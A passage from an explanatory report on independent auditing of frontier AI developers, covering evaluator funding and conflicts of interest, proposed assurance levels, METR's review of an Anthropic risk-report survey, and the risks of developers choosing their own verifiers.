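| SB 53 | In force since 2026 | No | Decisions that the developer's own framework covers, and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| SB 813 | In force from January 2027 | No | Whatever a developer asks a verifier to assess |
| AB 1405 | Auditors must register from January 2029 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law, if the developer has them audited |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Yes, if it is among the largest | Risk management |
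| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Only by its own promise | Safety practices |

### Who pays the evaluators and who can publish

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch models being trained, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Unlike someone testing the finished model, an evaluator with this access could ask why a safety team needed an exemption.

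Anthropic pays for the work and is also Accenture's business partner. The two companies have run a joint group since December 2025 to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's products. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales elsewhere at Accenture. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developer they assess.

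Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, and has since agreed to give six METR employees inside access.

Evaluators that take no money from AI companies are not necessarily fully independent of them. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no other payment. It has disclosed that this free use, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A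 strict ban on personal ties could leave too few qualified evaluators, but METR could keep people with the closest ties off a particular review.

The developer also decides how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its tests and ended up with four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should set how extensive evaluations have to be.

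More time would not remove the weaknesses of model tests that Schuett described, such as results that do not carry over to real use. An evaluator inside the company could partly make up for them by examining how staff train and monitor the model, an approach that does not depend on the model behaving naturally in a test.

The terms for publishing outside evaluations vary. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research limits redactions to confidential information. An investor writing in Financial Express suggests that if a company claims a finding is too dangerous to publish, an independent security expert should decide what to leave out, and that the public version should record the evaluator's conclusion and any important disagreement.

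This could stop a company from citing security to hide embarrassing findings. For most findings, it would pose little security risk, since a reader can learn that a safety team broke a rule without learning how to make a weapon.

### Levels of assurance

Because the terms vary so much, "independently audited" can mean very different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

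At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current practice achieves and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level. Auditors at this level get more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. At the third level, auditors take even less for granted, and at the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

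A developer might claim that no one has misused its exemptions from a weapons filter. An auditor at the lowest level might test the filter and accept the company's list of people who can switch it off. At the second level, she might read the approvals, interview staff and compare the list with actual access, as in the earlier example audit. At the fourth, she would also need to know that nobody had altered the logs before she saw them.

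Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, and before moving the other way, which California's law does not require. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the auditors' conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

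They also propose that an audit expire when its assumptions no longer hold. A finding that only 20 people can bypass a filter, for example, would expire if the company moved to a new access system. This is a better rule than a yearly certificate, but somebody has to tell the auditor about the change.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and wider use of audits would bring these organisations more work. That is a reason to examine their case for audits carefully, though stricter rules on conflicts of interest would also apply to their employers.

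### METR's review of a staff survey

An outside review from early 2026 shows what an evaluator can find even with limited access. Anthropic's February Risk Report had concluded that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe. The model did so well on most of the company's tests that few were still useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

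METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen earlier questions. These sources let METR examine how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The results would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40 per cent or 1 per cent, though only 1 per cent would do much to reassure someone trying to rule out a catastrophe.

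Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

Following up only with these five was a problem. They may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic thought, but some of the other 11 could have misunderstood it in the opposite direction, and nobody asked them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

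The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. The opening line described the survey to employees as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR added that its earlier experiments made it doubt people's ability to judge how AI affects their work.

METR also questioned the argument built on the survey. A model that did all the programming, experiments and analysis could speed up AI progress enormously even if people still chose the direction of research, so showing that Opus 4.6 could not entirely replace a researcher did not rule out the danger.

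METR could not check Anthropic's argument that AI research would be the first kind of dangerous research to become automated, and so could serve as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate. METR also did not review whether Anthropic had good reason to keep its non-public evidence out of the report.

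METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use was not available when Anthropic released the model, so an evaluator who had to decide before the release would have needed much more evidence from the company.

The review began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. It had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

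METR's criticism improved Anthropic's account of its evidence after the company's internal reviewers had missed the inaccurate sentence before publication. But METR could not make Anthropic run a better survey or withhold a model until it had. A regulator could require developers to act on an evaluator's findings, but someone would still have to choose the evaluator.

### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

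Instead of writing technical rules, a government could set the safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to verify that developers achieve them. These organisations would compete to develop better tests. The main argument for this approach is that governments know too little about frontier AI to write good technical rules, and that the rules would soon be out of date.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act for this reason. They point out that the public learned about the summer's security incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them. They also expect a market for verification to draw engineers and security researchers out of the AI companies, where most of the expertise now is. Andrew Freedman has a stake in this model because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it.

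Supporters of outside verification compare AI with aircraft, since Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. The 737 MAX weakens this comparison, because the FAA had the final say but relied on Boeing employees and did not hear about several of their concerns. Licensed verifiers would at least not be company employees, but a regulator that relied on them too heavily could be just as poorly informed.

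The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Scholl makes the same objection in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, using credit-rating agencies as an example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Agencies that gave top ratings gained business immediately, while any penalty was years away and too small to threaten their survival.

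AI customers may not demand strict safety checks as buyers in other markets do. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because she could lose the building. A company buying an AI system may prefer the product whose developer spent less on safety, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Even verifiers who never bend their judgement for a client can fail if developers are free to shop around.

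**Illustration 10. Shopping for a pass works even if every verifier is honest.** Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five verifiers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. A developer that must accept one verifier chosen at random gets a pass 20 per cent of the time. If it can try all five and publish only a pass, it gets one 67 per cent of the time, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

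A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approach, or by assigning verifiers at random. Random assignment was part of the package of reforms that made pollution audits in Gujarat more truthful. Scholl warns that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve private verification.

An AI regulator could reward verifiers for finding faults planted to test them, much as auditors in the Gujarat experiment earned rewards for accurate readings. Rewarding verifiers for judging the chance of a catastrophe would be harder, because nobody can check those judgments against a measurement a few weeks later.

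The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. This works best for harms that the insurer can afford. In the earlier example of a $50 billion disaster, if the developer paid $5 billion and insurers paid another $10 billion, outsiders would still bear the remaining $35 billion. Neither the developer nor the insurers would have a financial reason to worry about that part.

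Freedman and Hadfield think that insurers need independent verification first, because they now have no trusted way to judge the risk of a catastrophe. The two proposals could therefore be combined by having the insurer hire the verifier. The developer would then no longer choose who checks it, and the verifier would work for a client that wants to know about bad risks before covering them.

A shared fund is another way to separate the verifier from the company it checks. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board recommends an industry-wide fund in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). The member acknowledges that having Meta as its only funder leaves the Board vulnerable, but maintains that this has not compromised its independence. The Board now recruits its own members, and its decisions on individual cases bind Meta, but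 its wider recommendations do not. An AI evaluator with the same powers could order a developer to withdraw a particular exemption, but could only recommend changes to the policy that allowed the exemption.

Someone also has to check the verifiers, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Revoking it may be difficult in practice. Freedman told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems, so closing a careless one could leave developers without enough auditors. Scholl points out that governments have already spared large accounting firms for fear of having too few left.
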